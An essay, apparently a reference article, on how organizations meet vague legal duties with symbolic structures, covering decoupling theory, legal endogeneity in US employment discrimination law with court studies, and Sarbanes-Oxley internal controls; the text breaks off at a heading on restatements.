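# Symbolic compliance when the law requires organizational outcomes that cannot be measured

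## Decoupling, symbolic compliance and duties that cannot be measured

A law may limit a factory to a fixed number of grams of a pollutant per hour, and an inspector can check with a meter whether the factory complies. Another law may require a company to give its customers' personal data "appropriate" protection. That law specifies no quantity, so the company, the inspector and perhaps a judge each have to work out what counts as appropriate. A duty is vague when the statute uses a word such as "reasonable", "appropriate" or "effective" and gives no test for whether the duty has been met.

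A company under a vague duty still has to show that it is doing something, and the easiest things to show are a written policy, an officer in charge, a training course or an audit report. These are symbolic structures, meaning policies, offices, procedures or documents that signal attention to law, whether or not they work. Symbolic compliance is meeting a legal duty with symbolic structures that do little for the duty's purpose. Organizations can do this under laws on employment discrimination, financial reporting, data protection, cybersecurity and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Organizational sociologists have tried since the 1970s to explain why organizations respond in this way. Scholars of regulation have asked why governments write duties that encourage this response.

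### Why organizations keep structures that do not govern their work

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that social expectations help explain why organizations have offices, departments and written procedures. Earlier theories assumed that these structures exist because they coordinate work, but field researchers repeatedly found that people broke the rules, decisions were not carried out, and evaluations were too vague to guide anyone. Modern societies hold shared beliefs about what a properly run organization has, such as a personnel department or a safety program, and statutes, professional schooling and the courts' ideas of negligence reinforce those beliefs. An organization that adopts the expected elements gains legitimacy, so people trust it, fund it and question it less, whether or not those elements improve the work.

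In one of their examples, the owner of a building needs a No Smoking sign to avoid a charge of negligence, and in the extreme case to stop the state from closing the building, even if nobody enforces the ban. In another, a company employs economists. Perhaps nobody reads or believes their forecasts, but if a plan fails, the managers can produce the forecasts to show that they decided prudently.

General rules fit particular work badly, however. A curriculum that the government mandates may not suit the pupils in the room. An organization that dropped the rule would lose legitimacy, and one that applied it strictly would harm the work, so many keep the formal structure but let the work depart from it. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling, and the term now covers any lasting gap between an organization's formal structure and what it does or achieves. They describe several ways organizations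 maintain the gap. Managers delegate tasks to professionals whom they do not inspect. Organizations also keep their goals vague. Hospitals, for example, speak of treating patients rather than curing them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government offices help by accepting credentials at face value, because that relationship is more stable than one built on inspection.

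The room for this depends on how easily outsiders can judge the output. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit it in court more easily than they can a high-school graduate. But Meyer and Rowan warn against treating such differences as fixed properties of the product. American schools once gave fairly specific training, which people judged by strict standards of efficiency, and later moved to broader services, which people judge by certificates. An outcome can become harder to measure over time, and the organizations under scrutiny may contribute to the change, so some suspicion is warranted when a regulated industry insists that its results cannot be measured. The article offers theory with illustrations and closes by proposing tests that other researchers would have to run.

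### Policies nobody follows and policies that do not work

Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that researchers had mostly studied policy-practice decoupling, in which an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out. They thought researchers were missing a more common gap, means-ends decoupling, in which the organization carries out the policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose.

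Share buybacks are an example of policy-practice decoupling. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they had their managers under control, and many announced programs to buy back their own shares. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed these programs over six years and found that some firms carried them out while others largely did not. A later review, *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), reports that the sample was 412 companies and that decoupling was more likely where top executives had power over the board.

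*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a case of means-ends decoupling in American meat inspection, though it does not use the word "decoupling". Statute required federal inspectors to be present in meat plants continuously and to check carcasses by sight and smell, a routine known as "poke and sniff". Because microbial contamination is hard to see or smell, an inspector could do every check faithfully and still pass meat that would make people ill, so the policy missed part of its purpose even when inspectors followed it.

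Stricter scrutiny affects these gaps differently. If a regulator suspects that a firm's security training exists only on paper, it can demand attendance records and interview staff, and a firm that had done nothing will now have to hold the training. This narrows the policy-practice gap. But attendance records don't show whether the training prevents break-ins. If nobody knows whether it does, more inspection gives the firm no reason to find out, and may well draw money toward whatever the inspectors count. Jabbouri and colleagues, who reviewed 60 articles, describe the same sequence, in which monitoring pushes organizations from symbolic adoption into real implementation and the failure then reappears between implementation and goal. Their synthesis is qualitative, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often firms go through the whole sequence. Bromley and Powell add that trying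 to monitor activities whose effects are unclear makes internal structures more complex, leads to endless reform, and diverts resources from the organization's main goals.

In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) argues that opacity encourages means-ends decoupling. Opacity is the difficulty outsiders have in seeing practices, tracing their effects and measuring results. Wijen also argues that strictly enforcing a standard can hinder its goal.

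Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to calling both gaps decoupling. They argue that policy-practice decoupling concerns legitimacy and ends when observers stop extending good faith and start imposing sanctions. A policy that is carried out but fails is, in their view, ineffective, which is a technical problem of design and performance. They also point out that the two ideas rest on incompatible theories of knowledge, because Meyer and Rowan's tradition treats ends as things people construct and revise, whereas a means-ends gap presupposes a fixed end. This seems fair as a point about theory. For someone drafting or enforcing a law, it is mostly a reason to distinguish the two gaps carefully, because a penalty that closes one may not affect the other.

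### How a firm's idea of compliance becomes the law's

Meyer and Rowan describe pressure that runs mostly from society to the organization, though they note that powerful firms try to shape the rules, as when car makers seek to influence what judges will regard as an adequate car. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) built a model around organizations' influence on the law, based on American civil rights law. She calls this legal endogeneity, the process by which courts and regulators come to accept the regulated organizations' own idea of compliance. ("Endogenous" means arising from inside the system.) The steps are as follows, illustrated by a complaint procedure for employees.

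1. **Ambiguous law.** A statute forbids discrimination without telling an employer what it must do to comply.
2. **Professionals frame the risk.** Lawyers, consultants and personnel managers tell employers what the statute probably means and how much a lawsuit could hurt. They recommend a complaint procedure.
3. **Symbolic structures spread.** Employers adopt the procedure because advisers recommend it and because other employers have it. Soon a firm without one looks careless.
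4. **Managerialization.** Managers recast legal aims as management aims, such as lower risk or better morale. The officer who receives a complaint may come to treat it as a quarrel between colleagues that needs calming down, and the question whether anyone broke the law drops out of view.
5. **The structures enter disputes.** When an employee sues, the employer points to the procedure. Lawyers on both sides have absorbed the same picture of what a law-abiding employer looks like.
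6. **Courts defer.** Deference here means treating the existence of a structure as evidence of compliance without examining whether it works.

After the last step, the ambiguous statute has a clearer meaning, much of it supplied by the firms it was supposed to govern. The next employer's lawyer can then recommend the procedure with more confidence, which makes the sequence more likely to repeat. Professionals play an important part throughout. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's book, Dobbin writes that diversity consultants, government regulators, insurance underwriters, judges and even plaintiffs' attorneys, among others, helped develop and justify the symbolic measures.

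*Let's Talk* (2019), another commentary on the book, applies it to financial regulation and picks out three factors that Edelman holds responsible: ambiguous law, the presence of legal intermediaries and a lack of clear outcome measures. The lack of measures is particularly harmful at the stage of deference, because a judge who could look up whether an employer treats people fairly would have less need to ask whether it has a procedure. Edelman's evidence comes from employment discrimination law, and it is unclear how well the sequence describes fields where lawsuits are rare or a specialist agency handles most enforcement.

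### Four reasons an outcome may resist measurement

"Cannot be measured" covers the four situations described below, and a remedy for one can be useless in another. The division is this reference's own. It overlaps with Wijen's concept of opacity, but his concept leaves out disagreement about what the goal is.

*The firm has the information, but outsiders cannot see it.* A company may know exactly how many of its computers lack a security update and tell nobody. In Massachusetts, firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must draw up plans for using less, but the state treats those plans as proprietary, so neighbors cannot read them. Inspection rights, protection for whistleblowers, penalties for false data and independent measurement can help outsiders get accurate information.

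Some outcomes cannot be observed until later, sometimes much later. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. On an ordinary day, a chemical plant heading for an accident may have the same accident-free record as a well-run one. An inspector with access to every file would see more than the public does but still could not observe the outcome. The delay can also be short, as when meat has to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive.

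*No agreed definition exists.* Two people can see all of a firm's hiring data and still disagree about whether the hiring was fair, because one judges it by how the firm treated each applicant and the other by who got the jobs. More data will not settle that disagreement, so somebody with authority has to choose a definition. If the legislature does not, the choice falls to the courts or, by the route Edelman describes, to the firms.

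*No known method reliably produces the outcome*, even though the goal may be clear and success easy to recognize. Jabbouri and colleagues mention a research consortium whose partners put substantial resources into a joint project that still missed its goal. Such an outcome can be measured afterward, but a regulator cannot require it in advance or infer from a failure that the firm was careless. The regulator judges effort instead, and effort generates records whether or not it was well directed.

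A single duty can have more than one of these problems. For example, protecting a computer system against attackers involves facts the firm keeps to itself and weaknesses nobody has found yet.

### Why regulators ask for plans, and what plans prove

Coglianese and Lazer identify three points at which a regulator can intervene in a firm's activities. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or steps, and performance-based regulation sets a result. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, while the firm is still planning. It requires the firm to plan, document and review its own handling of a risk, without fixing the method or the result. A typical rule requires the firm to identify hazards, choose measures against them, train its staff, monitor, and correct what goes wrong.

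The choice among these instruments depends on how easily government can assess results and how easily it can find a method that suits every firm. A performance standard is practical when results are easy to assess, either directly or through a good proxy. For example, a regulator can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel used. A common method is easier to find when the firms in an industry are similar and their technology is stable. A regulator that can neither measure results nor identify one good method has no conventional option left. It also knows far less about the firms' operations than they do. Coglianese and Lazer argue that there is a strong theoretical case for management-based regulation under these conditions.

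It works only if firms plan seriously and then act, and the same article has a small model of when they will. Planning costs the firm *C*. Carrying out the plan brings a payoff *M*, which is negative if the plan costs the firm more than it gains. A firm that does not plan faces an expected penalty *P*₁, and one that plans and then does nothing faces *P*₂. The firm therefore compares three results:

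- no plan: −*P*₁
- a plan that it shelves: −*C* − *P*₂
- a plan that it carries out: *M* − *C*

Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is one where neither planning nor acting pays for itself. In an invented example, planning costs a firm $100,000, carrying out the plan costs it another $2 million, and the expected penalty for having no plan (*P*₁) is $300,000. If the regulator can check plans but not whether firms carry them out, the expected penalty for shelving a plan (*P*₂) is zero. The firm then loses $300,000 without a plan, $100,000 with a shelved plan and $2.1 million with a plan in operation, so it writes the plan and shelves it. These incentives are enough to produce policy-practice decoupling, even without Meyer and Rowan's beliefs about proper organizations. To get the plan carried out, the regulator has to raise both expected penalties, by making detection more likely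 or sanctions harsher. *P*₂ must exceed $2 million, or shelving the plan stays cheaper than acting on it, and *P*₁ must exceed $2.1 million, or the firm does better to write no plan at all.

If a regulator can verify that a firm carried out its plan but lacks the expertise to judge the plan, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to carry out plans that minimize their own costs. This is likely to produce means-ends decoupling, in which firms complete every item on a plan that does little to achieve its purpose. Regulators often lack the necessary expertise. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by Congress's auditors, which found that federal meat inspectors typically lacked the knowledge to evaluate firms' safety plans.

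Under management-based regulation, a document is legitimate evidence of compliance because the duty is largely to analyze and record. The same document can also be accepted in place of the result the regulation is meant to produce. Which of these happens depends on how well the link between the record and the outcome is understood. A log showing that meat reached a temperature that kills bacteria is evidence about the meat, because the effect of heat on bacteria is well understood. The rules in Massachusetts, by contrast, require a firm to show a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. A long file convinces a reader of that effort more easily than a short one, but its length has no known relation to the quantity of chemicals the firm uses.

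More detailed rules help somewhat. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists the situations that a plant's operating instructions must cover, from startup to emergency shutdown. An inspector can at least see whether a section is missing, though a complete set of instructions may still be poor. Detailed rules also reduce flexibility, which was the main reason for leaving the planning to firms.

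People can produce documents of this kind sincerely. Meyer and Rowan argue that the confidence ceremonial structures generate is "in no way fraudulent", since staff who believe in the organization put in effort behind the scenes to make things work. They take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall. A training officer who runs every scheduled session and believes in the course is not deceiving anyone, even if the course changes nothing. An empty policy can also change practice later. Haack and Schoeneborn point to research in which firms made public promises they were not yet keeping, critics held them to their word, and practice moved toward the policy, a change known as recoupling. Because symbolic compliance can be sincere, an enforcement agency that looks only for lies will miss much of it. A firm may truthfully report that it has a policy and follows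 it, and the agency would still have to find out whether the policy does any good.

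## Employment discrimination law in the United States

Edelman developed the idea of legal endogeneity by studying how employers responded to American civil rights law, especially Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and it now covers private employers with 15 or more employees. Congress did not define "discriminate" or list steps that would guarantee an employer's compliance.

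The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) could enforce Title VII only by negotiating with employers until 1972, when Congress allowed it to sue them. It also issued guidelines and required organizations with 100 or more employees to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workforce each year. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson issued in 1965 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies with at least $50,000 in federal contracts to draw up affirmative action plans for hiring and promoting more women and minorities.

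The courts had to work out what discrimination was, and they recognized several kinds. In a disparate treatment case, an employee claims that the employer treated them worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. A disparate impact case challenges a rule that looks neutral, such as a written test, but shuts out more people from one group without a good business reason. Hostile work environment cases concern harassment. Disparate treatment is by far the most common claim, and it usually depends on the employer's motive.

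Motive is hard to prove. Suppose a manager promotes a white employee over a Black colleague and explains that the white employee interviewed better. The firm's records will contain the interview scores but not the reasons for them, so they can't settle whether race affected the scores, and even the manager may not know.

### How the grievance procedure spread

A formal grievance procedure is a written policy that lets an employee appeal a manager's decision through two or more higher levels of management. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traces these procedures in the United States to the First World War, when employers set up company-run unions with grievance procedures to keep independent unions out. After a 1935 statute gave workers the right to bargain collectively, independent unions won grievance procedures across unionized industry. Most employees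 without a union had no similar procedure, so their boss's decision was final.

No civil rights statute, order or agency guideline required a grievance procedure for nonunion employees, but the number of these procedures grew exponentially between 1964 and 1983 in the 52 organizations that Edelman studied. In a survey she cites, 10 to 15 percent of companies with 100 or more employees had a formal complaint procedure for nonunion staff in 1979, and about a third had one in 1984.

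Edelman used event-history analysis to find out which organizations adopted first. The method estimates how likely an organization that has not yet adopted something is to do so at a given time. Organizations adopted sooner if they were closer to the public sector, had more employees or had a more distinct personnel function. In her account, civil rights law made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and these organizations were the most exposed to criticism. The pattern fits that account, but it would also fit the explanation that large organizations have more disputes and want an orderly way to handle them. Edelman accepts that it would be very hard to separate the motives of legitimacy, efficiency and control, and she did not try to test one against another.

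The nonunion procedures copied the form of the union ones, with fixed steps and time limits, but they were less likely to let an employee bring counsel, give the employee's side a share in the decision, or end with an impartial outsider such as an arbitrator.

Advisers recommended these procedures to employers. In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999) examined 85 articles from the professional literature, published between 1964 and 1989. In these articles, advisers told employers that a grievance procedure would protect them legally. The paper's subtitle calls grievance procedures a "rational myth", meaning a widespread belief that some structure is the sensible answer to a problem, held without proof that it works.

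A grievance procedure could protect an employer in two ways. Employees might take their complaints to the personnel office instead of a government agency, and if an employee sued anyway, the judge might count the procedure in the employer's favor. Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger used a national survey of employers to test whether procedures reduced complaints to outside agencies. In regressions on 205 organizations, grievance procedures specifically for discrimination complaints had no significant effect on the number of these complaints.

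This is decent but inconclusive evidence against what the advisers promised. A sample of 205 can miss a modest effect. Employers with a history of complaints may also be more likely to adopt a procedure, which would hide any reduction that followed. The result also does not show whether the procedures reduced discrimination, because complaints are a poor measure of it. Employees file few complaints when they fear retaliation and may file more when they trust the system.

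### How the courts made the promise come true

Judges decided whether employers received the second kind of protection. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), a bank argued before the Supreme Court that it should not be liable for a supervisor's sexual harassment because it had a policy against discrimination and a grievance procedure that the employee had not used. The Court found this insufficient. The policy did not mention sexual harassment, and the procedure apparently required the employee to complain first to her supervisor, the man she accused. But the Court added that the bank's argument would have been much stronger if its procedure had done more to encourage victims to come forward, which gave employers' lawyers a reason to recommend procedures that did.

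Twelve years later, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Court turned that remark into a defense. An employer is liable for harassment by a supervisor, but if the harassment did not lead to a dismissal, demotion or similar action, the employer can avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities for protection or correction it offered. A policy with a complaint procedure is the obvious evidence for the first requirement, though it is not strictly necessary. For the second, the Court said that an unreasonable failure to use the complaint procedure would normally be enough.

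The last of the 85 articles appeared nine years before these decisions. The advisers had told employers that grievance procedures gave legal protection when no statute provided it, and employers had adopted the procedures widely. The Supreme Court then made the advice correct for this class of cases. This sequence makes the later steps of legal endogeneity unusually easy to see.

The Court did not tell judges to accept every procedure, however. It ruled that the city of Boca Raton could not use the new defense because the city had never given its harassment policy to the lifeguards and other beach staff, and the policy did not assure them that they could bypass a harassing supervisor. "Reasonable care" is a vague duty like the ones it was meant to clarify, so its effect depends on how closely lower-court judges examine what the employer has set up.

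### What judges did with the structures

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, measured how closely the lower courts examined employers' compliance structures. They sampled every fiftieth federal employment discrimination decision in the Westlaw legal database, for a total of 1,024 district (trial) and circuit (appeals) court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training in the coding scheme read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 kinds of structure, including grievance procedures, antidiscrimination policies, employee handbooks and formal performance evaluations.

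Krieger and colleagues distinguish three forms of deference. In the simplest, the judge never asks whether the structure was adequate. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination and held against the employee his failure to challenge his dismissal through the hospital's grievance procedure. The personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless". The court also accepted the hospital's explanation that it was reducing its workforce, although the employee was the only person it dismissed.

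Other judges call the structure adequate but recite facts that show otherwise. In *Lacy v. Ameritech*, the employer had used a formal rating system to decide whom to lay off. The plaintiff gave examples of white employees in a similar position who had fared better under the supposedly neutral system. The employer had also changed the system retroactively and ranked the plaintiff much too low on one relevant criterion. The court dismissed all this as irrelevant.

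In the third form, the judge admits that the structure is defective and relies on it anyway. Krieger and colleagues illustrate this with *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), which a New York trial court decided just after their sample ends. The company's harassment policy told employees to report to their immediate supervisor, who was the plaintiff's alleged harasser, and did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The plaintiff testified that she and several coworkers had been afraid to complain. The court acknowledged the reporting problem but ruled for the company, because "the law is very clear that any reasonable policy will do". The Supreme Court had criticized the same kind of reporting rule in *Meritor* fourteen years earlier.

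Judges can also examine how an employer uses a compliance structure in practice. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company refused to promote a woman who was married to another employee and cited its rule against nepotism. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there and had not mentioned it to her until she filed a complaint. Her promotion would not have broken the rule as written, and she won the case.

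The coders did not classify an opinion as deferential if the judge considered adequacy even briefly, and they did not assess whether the judge was right. Krieger and colleagues therefore treat their figures for deference as a lower bound.

### How much deference is worth to an employer

Employees won at least a partial victory in 43 percent of the opinions. Krieger and colleagues used logistic regression on 989 of the opinions to test how the treatment of structures was related to that outcome, controlling for the employee's race, sex and occupation, the type of court and claim, and the year. The table gives their main estimates. The last column converts each coefficient into a multiplier on the employee's odds of winning at least a partial victory.

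| What the judge did with a structure | Average number per opinion | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred to it | 0.40 | −1.10 | 0.33 |
| Examined it and found it adequate | 0.22 | −1.19 | 0.30 |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | 0.20 | +4.23 | about 69 |

A coefficient in this kind of regression is a change in the natural logarithm of the odds, so −1.10 means multiplying the odds by *e*^−1.10, or about 0.33. Each structure that a judge defers to is therefore associated with a reduction of about two thirds in the employee's odds of at least a partial victory. For an employee who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance (odds of 1 to 1), the chance is 25 percent with one such structure (1 to 3) and 10 percent with two (1 to 9).

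In the first two rows, an employee loses nearly as much when the judge defers to a structure without examining whether it works as when the judge examines it and decides that it does. By the averages in the table, judges deferred to about as many structures as they examined. The estimate in the third row is much less precise, but a finding that a structure was inadequate clearly helped employees a great deal, so they had much to gain from getting judges to examine the structures.

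Deference also became more common. In the district courts, it appeared in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the circuit courts, it appeared in none before 1980 but in almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. This roughly fits legal endogeneity theory, which predicts that the structures spread among employers first and that courts give them weight afterward.

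### Whether deference changes who wins

Krieger and colleagues do not claim to have proved that deference causes employers to win, because they had only the written opinions. A judge might rule for an employer because its grievance procedure suggests that it was fair, or might rule for it on other grounds and mention the procedure to make the decision look better.

They doubt that the second explanation accounts for most of the pattern. If conservative judges were using structures as an excuse, controlling for the judges' politics should shrink the coefficient, but it stays at about −1.1. The association also holds among opinions by the same judge, and it is stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favor employees. By the study's estimates, each structure a judge defers to is associated with about 80 percent lower odds for the employee before a clearly liberal judge and about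 50 percent lower odds before a clearly conservative one. That difference is less certain than the main result because it falls just short of statistical significance in some of the checks.

Their other argument is procedural. When an employer asks for summary judgment, meaning a ruling without a trial, the judge must not draw inferences against the employee. Treating a policy as a sign of the employer's innocence is such an inference. A judge who wanted to disguise a decision would be unwise to rely on a step that the Supreme Court has prohibited, especially a trial judge, whom an appeals court can reverse. Yet in 450 opinions on summary judgment in disparate treatment cases, the coefficient was −1.18. Krieger and colleagues conclude that judges often don't notice they are making an inference.

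This is a good argument against deliberate pretext, but weak cases could produce the same pattern. The controls do not include the strength of the employee's evidence or the skill of the employee's lawyer. A judge has little reason to examine a grievance procedure that the employee's lawyer never challenges, and a lawyer who overlooks the procedure may overlook other things too. Some of the association between judges' deference and employees' losses could therefore come from cases the employees would have lost anyway. Krieger and colleagues themselves note that many plaintiffs' lawyers do not realize how much an unchallenged structure can hurt a disparate treatment claim.

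They also argue that the direction of causation matters less than it seems, because employers and their lawyers read opinions in which a company had a policy and won, and conclude that policies protect them, whatever the judge's reasons were. This is plausible, but the study did not measure what employers believe.

### More deference where the judge has to infer a motive

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analyzed the same set of opinions in an earlier article, *When organizations rule*. They found that judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked clout and when the legal theory required them to rule on something about the organization that nobody can observe.

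Motive is the main example. Judges deferred more in disparate treatment cases, where they had to infer intent from circumstantial evidence, than in hostile environment cases. One would expect the reverse, because a complaint procedure bears directly on a harassment claim, where the Supreme Court made it part of the employer's defense in *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, but has no obvious bearing on why a manager passed somebody over for promotion. The sample ends about eighteen months after those decisions, so it cannot show whether the difference lasted once courts had applied the defense for some years.

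The finding matters for vague duties in general because it connects deference to the difficulty of measurement within a single body of law. The courts, the period and most of the structures were the same, but judges relied on the structures more when what they had to decide was harder to observe. However, the two kinds of case also differ in other ways. Both articles use the same dataset, so the 2015 study is not an independent confirmation.

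American courts have long presumed that discrimination is abnormal, something that an irrational or unprofessional employer does. In *Furnco Construction v. Waters* (1978), the Supreme Court said that people do not usually act in a totally arbitrary way, "especially in a business setting". Krieger and colleagues suggest that this presumption makes a formal evaluation system evidence about motive, because the system is taken as a sign of a rational employer and only irrational employers are thought to discriminate. The presumption is weak because an orderly company can also discriminate systematically, and its evaluation forms may then record the bias as a low score.

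Judges may share this habit with other people. Krieger and colleagues cite experiments by Kaiser and others (2013) in which participants read descriptions of invented organizations. White and male participants judged an organization fairer to women and minorities if its description mentioned diversity structures, even when they also read facts showing that it had disadvantaged those groups. These experiments make the explanation more plausible but do not prove it, because the participants were not judges deciding real cases.

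### Which structures changed who became a manager

The court studies show how judges treated structures, but they can't show whether the structures did any good. To test that, researchers need an outcome they can count. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) used the share of women and minorities in management. Federal records on the workforces of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 let them track how the mix of managers changed after a workplace adopted a program.

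*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* compares three approaches employers took to diversity: making particular people responsible for it, trying to reduce managers' bias through training and feedback, and trying to make women and minority employees less isolated. As Krieger and colleagues summarize the results, structures with tangible goals for which the organization was accountable raised the numbers of women and minorities. Their example is an agreement with the federal office that supervised contractors, which set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting members of these groups. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs did little, and some may have harmed minority groups. Kalev and colleagues also found that putting somebody in charge, such as a diversity manager, could make the other programs more effective.

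The same office or program can therefore be symbolic in one firm and useful in another, depending partly on whether anyone is accountable for the result. These findings still need some caution because employers chose their programs, and one that appoints a diversity manager may already be more committed than one that buys a training course. Following workplaces over time helps account for differences that stay constant, but not for an employer becoming more committed at the same time as it adopts a program.

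The share of women and minorities in management is only a proxy for what Title VII requires. A firm could raise the share and still treat some employees unfairly, and a fair firm might have a low share because few qualified people applied. Congress specified in Title VII that employers are not required to give preferential treatment to correct an imbalance in their workforce. It thus declined to make the share the test of compliance, although the government could collect it every year.

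*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a critique of Edelman's *Working Law*, argues that managerialization is not always bad for race and gender equality at work. It might help, for instance, when a manager believes that fair promotions reduce staff turnover and so has a reason to keep them fair even when a lawsuit is unlikely. But the essay holds that the logic of the market and of liberal law often turns managerialization against equality, and blocks reforms that would make judges less deferential. Krieger and colleagues describe research on one way managerialization works against equality. Companies widened "diversity" to include things like style of dress, which drew attention away from race and sex.

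*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), from the same symposium, accepts that the theory explains how employers' responses undermine civil rights law, but raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. This seems to be the main gap in the theory. The sequence the theory describes could unfold the same way whether or not a procedure prevents discrimination, so a separate test of effectiveness is needed, like the one by Kalev and colleagues.

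It is also hard to say what the structures should achieve. Plitmann, in *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?*, applies critical race theory, which looks for racial hierarchy in the law itself, to the studies of diversity programs. Her title suggests that firms may be complying sincerely with a standard that is itself mostly symbolic, a possibility that Edelman's model tends not to emphasize. If Title VII requires only that employers avoid deliberate bias, a firm can obey it fully while its senior management stays white and male. Whether that counts as a failure of compliance or a limit of the statute depends on how one interprets the statute's purpose.

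The evidence also bears on a dispute among lawyers about how to enforce the law. Sturm (2001) and Lobel (2004) proposed that courts and agencies should encourage employers to design their own training, reporting channels and monitoring, an approach known as new governance. Like management-based regulation, it leaves the method to the firm. Krieger and colleagues object that it depends on courts telling working structures from cosmetic ones, and by 1999 judges were deferring to these structures without real scrutiny in about a third of opinions. They advise agencies that recommend formal policies to also use tangible measures of the policies' effect.

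They also want plaintiffs' lawyers to demand evidence about how other employees fared under a procedure and whether anyone has shown that it works. Lawyers can often find the first kind of evidence in the firm's own files. The second kind is much harder for one employee to get, since Kalev and colleagues needed three decades of data from 708 workplaces to test a handful of programs.

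## Sarbanes-Oxley and the duty to keep effective internal controls

An employee may never find out whether a complaint procedure prevents discrimination, but investors sometimes learn that a company's published accounts were wrong, because the company must publicly correct any serious error it finds. Since 2004, many American companies have also had to state each year whether their controls against such errors work. Researchers can therefore compare what a company reported about its controls with any errors later revealed in its accounts.

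Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report, and section 906 adds criminal penalties for knowingly certifying a false one. Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting, which means the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as requiring one employee to approve a payment and another to record it. Under section 404(a), management must assess each year whether these controls are effective and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine the controls too and issue a report on them, called the auditor's attestation.

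The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces these provisions and has also tried to apply internal-control law to cybersecurity. According to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), Congress exempted smaller companies from the attestation requirement in 2010 and, in 2012, many newly listed ones for up to five years. Management at the exempt companies must still assess internal controls itself.

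### How "effective" became something an auditor can test

The Act does not define what makes controls effective. The SEC's rules describe internal control as a process for providing "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements are reliable. That means a high level of assurance, but not certainty. Securities law defines it as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs, which still leaves the duty vague.

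A material weakness is a deficiency in the controls, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or catch a material misstatement in its accounts in time. A misstatement is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Management cannot call the controls effective if there is even one material weakness, so the annual assessment is pass or fail. But the definition concerns what could happen, so a company can have a material weakness in a year when its accounts are correct.

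Management also has to judge its controls against a recognized framework. Most American companies use the one from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), which five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives set up in the 1980s. COSO published the framework in 1992 and revised it in 2013. It divides internal control into five components: the control environment (roughly, the standards that senior people set), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. This history resembles the early steps of Edelman's legal endogeneity, because professionals had defined good control a decade before the law required it. The SEC then accepted their definition openly, in a rule, whereas judges in discrimination cases often adopted employers' ideas without noticing.

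The Act created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which wrote a standard for auditing controls. Audit fees rose steeply when the first version took effect in 2004. Critics complained that auditors were checking long lists of controls that had little to do with serious errors. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced the standard with one under which auditors start from the risk of a material misstatement and test the controls that address it. A 2011 SEC staff study found that compliance costs fell significantly after the change.

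### One control, from risk to attestation

Suppose a company sells industrial pumps, and its managers get a bonus if annual sales reach a target. Somebody might record a January sale in December. To guard against this, the company's controller, a senior accountant, compares every large sale from the last week of December with the shipping records before the books close, then signs a checklist.

The company records the risk and the control in a table and keeps the signed checklist. Later, someone other than the controller tests the control for management. The tester can check for the signature, or can pick several sales, obtain the shipping records independently and repeat the comparison. The auditor has the same choice, though the PCAOB's standard requires more evidence where the risk is higher. If the tests reveal a problem, management and the auditor decide how serious it is. The company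 discloses a material weakness in its annual report. A less serious problem, called a significant deficiency, is reported to the board's audit committee, but the company need not tell investors about it.

Compliance can become merely formal at almost any of these points. The company may copy last year's list of risks without asking whether the business has changed. The controller may sign without comparing anything, which is policy-practice decoupling, and a tester who looks only for signatures will not notice. Or the controller may faithfully compare every sale with shipping records that the warehouse manager has falsified, which is means-ends decoupling. The chief financial officer may also tell her to overlook one sale, and the checklist will not show it.

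The last decision is the hardest for an outsider to check. If the controller skipped a few comparisons and no error resulted, managers must still decide whether there was a "reasonable possibility" of a material misstatement. They would usually prefer to decide that there wasn't, and the company pays the auditor who reviews their decision.

### Restatements as a delayed test

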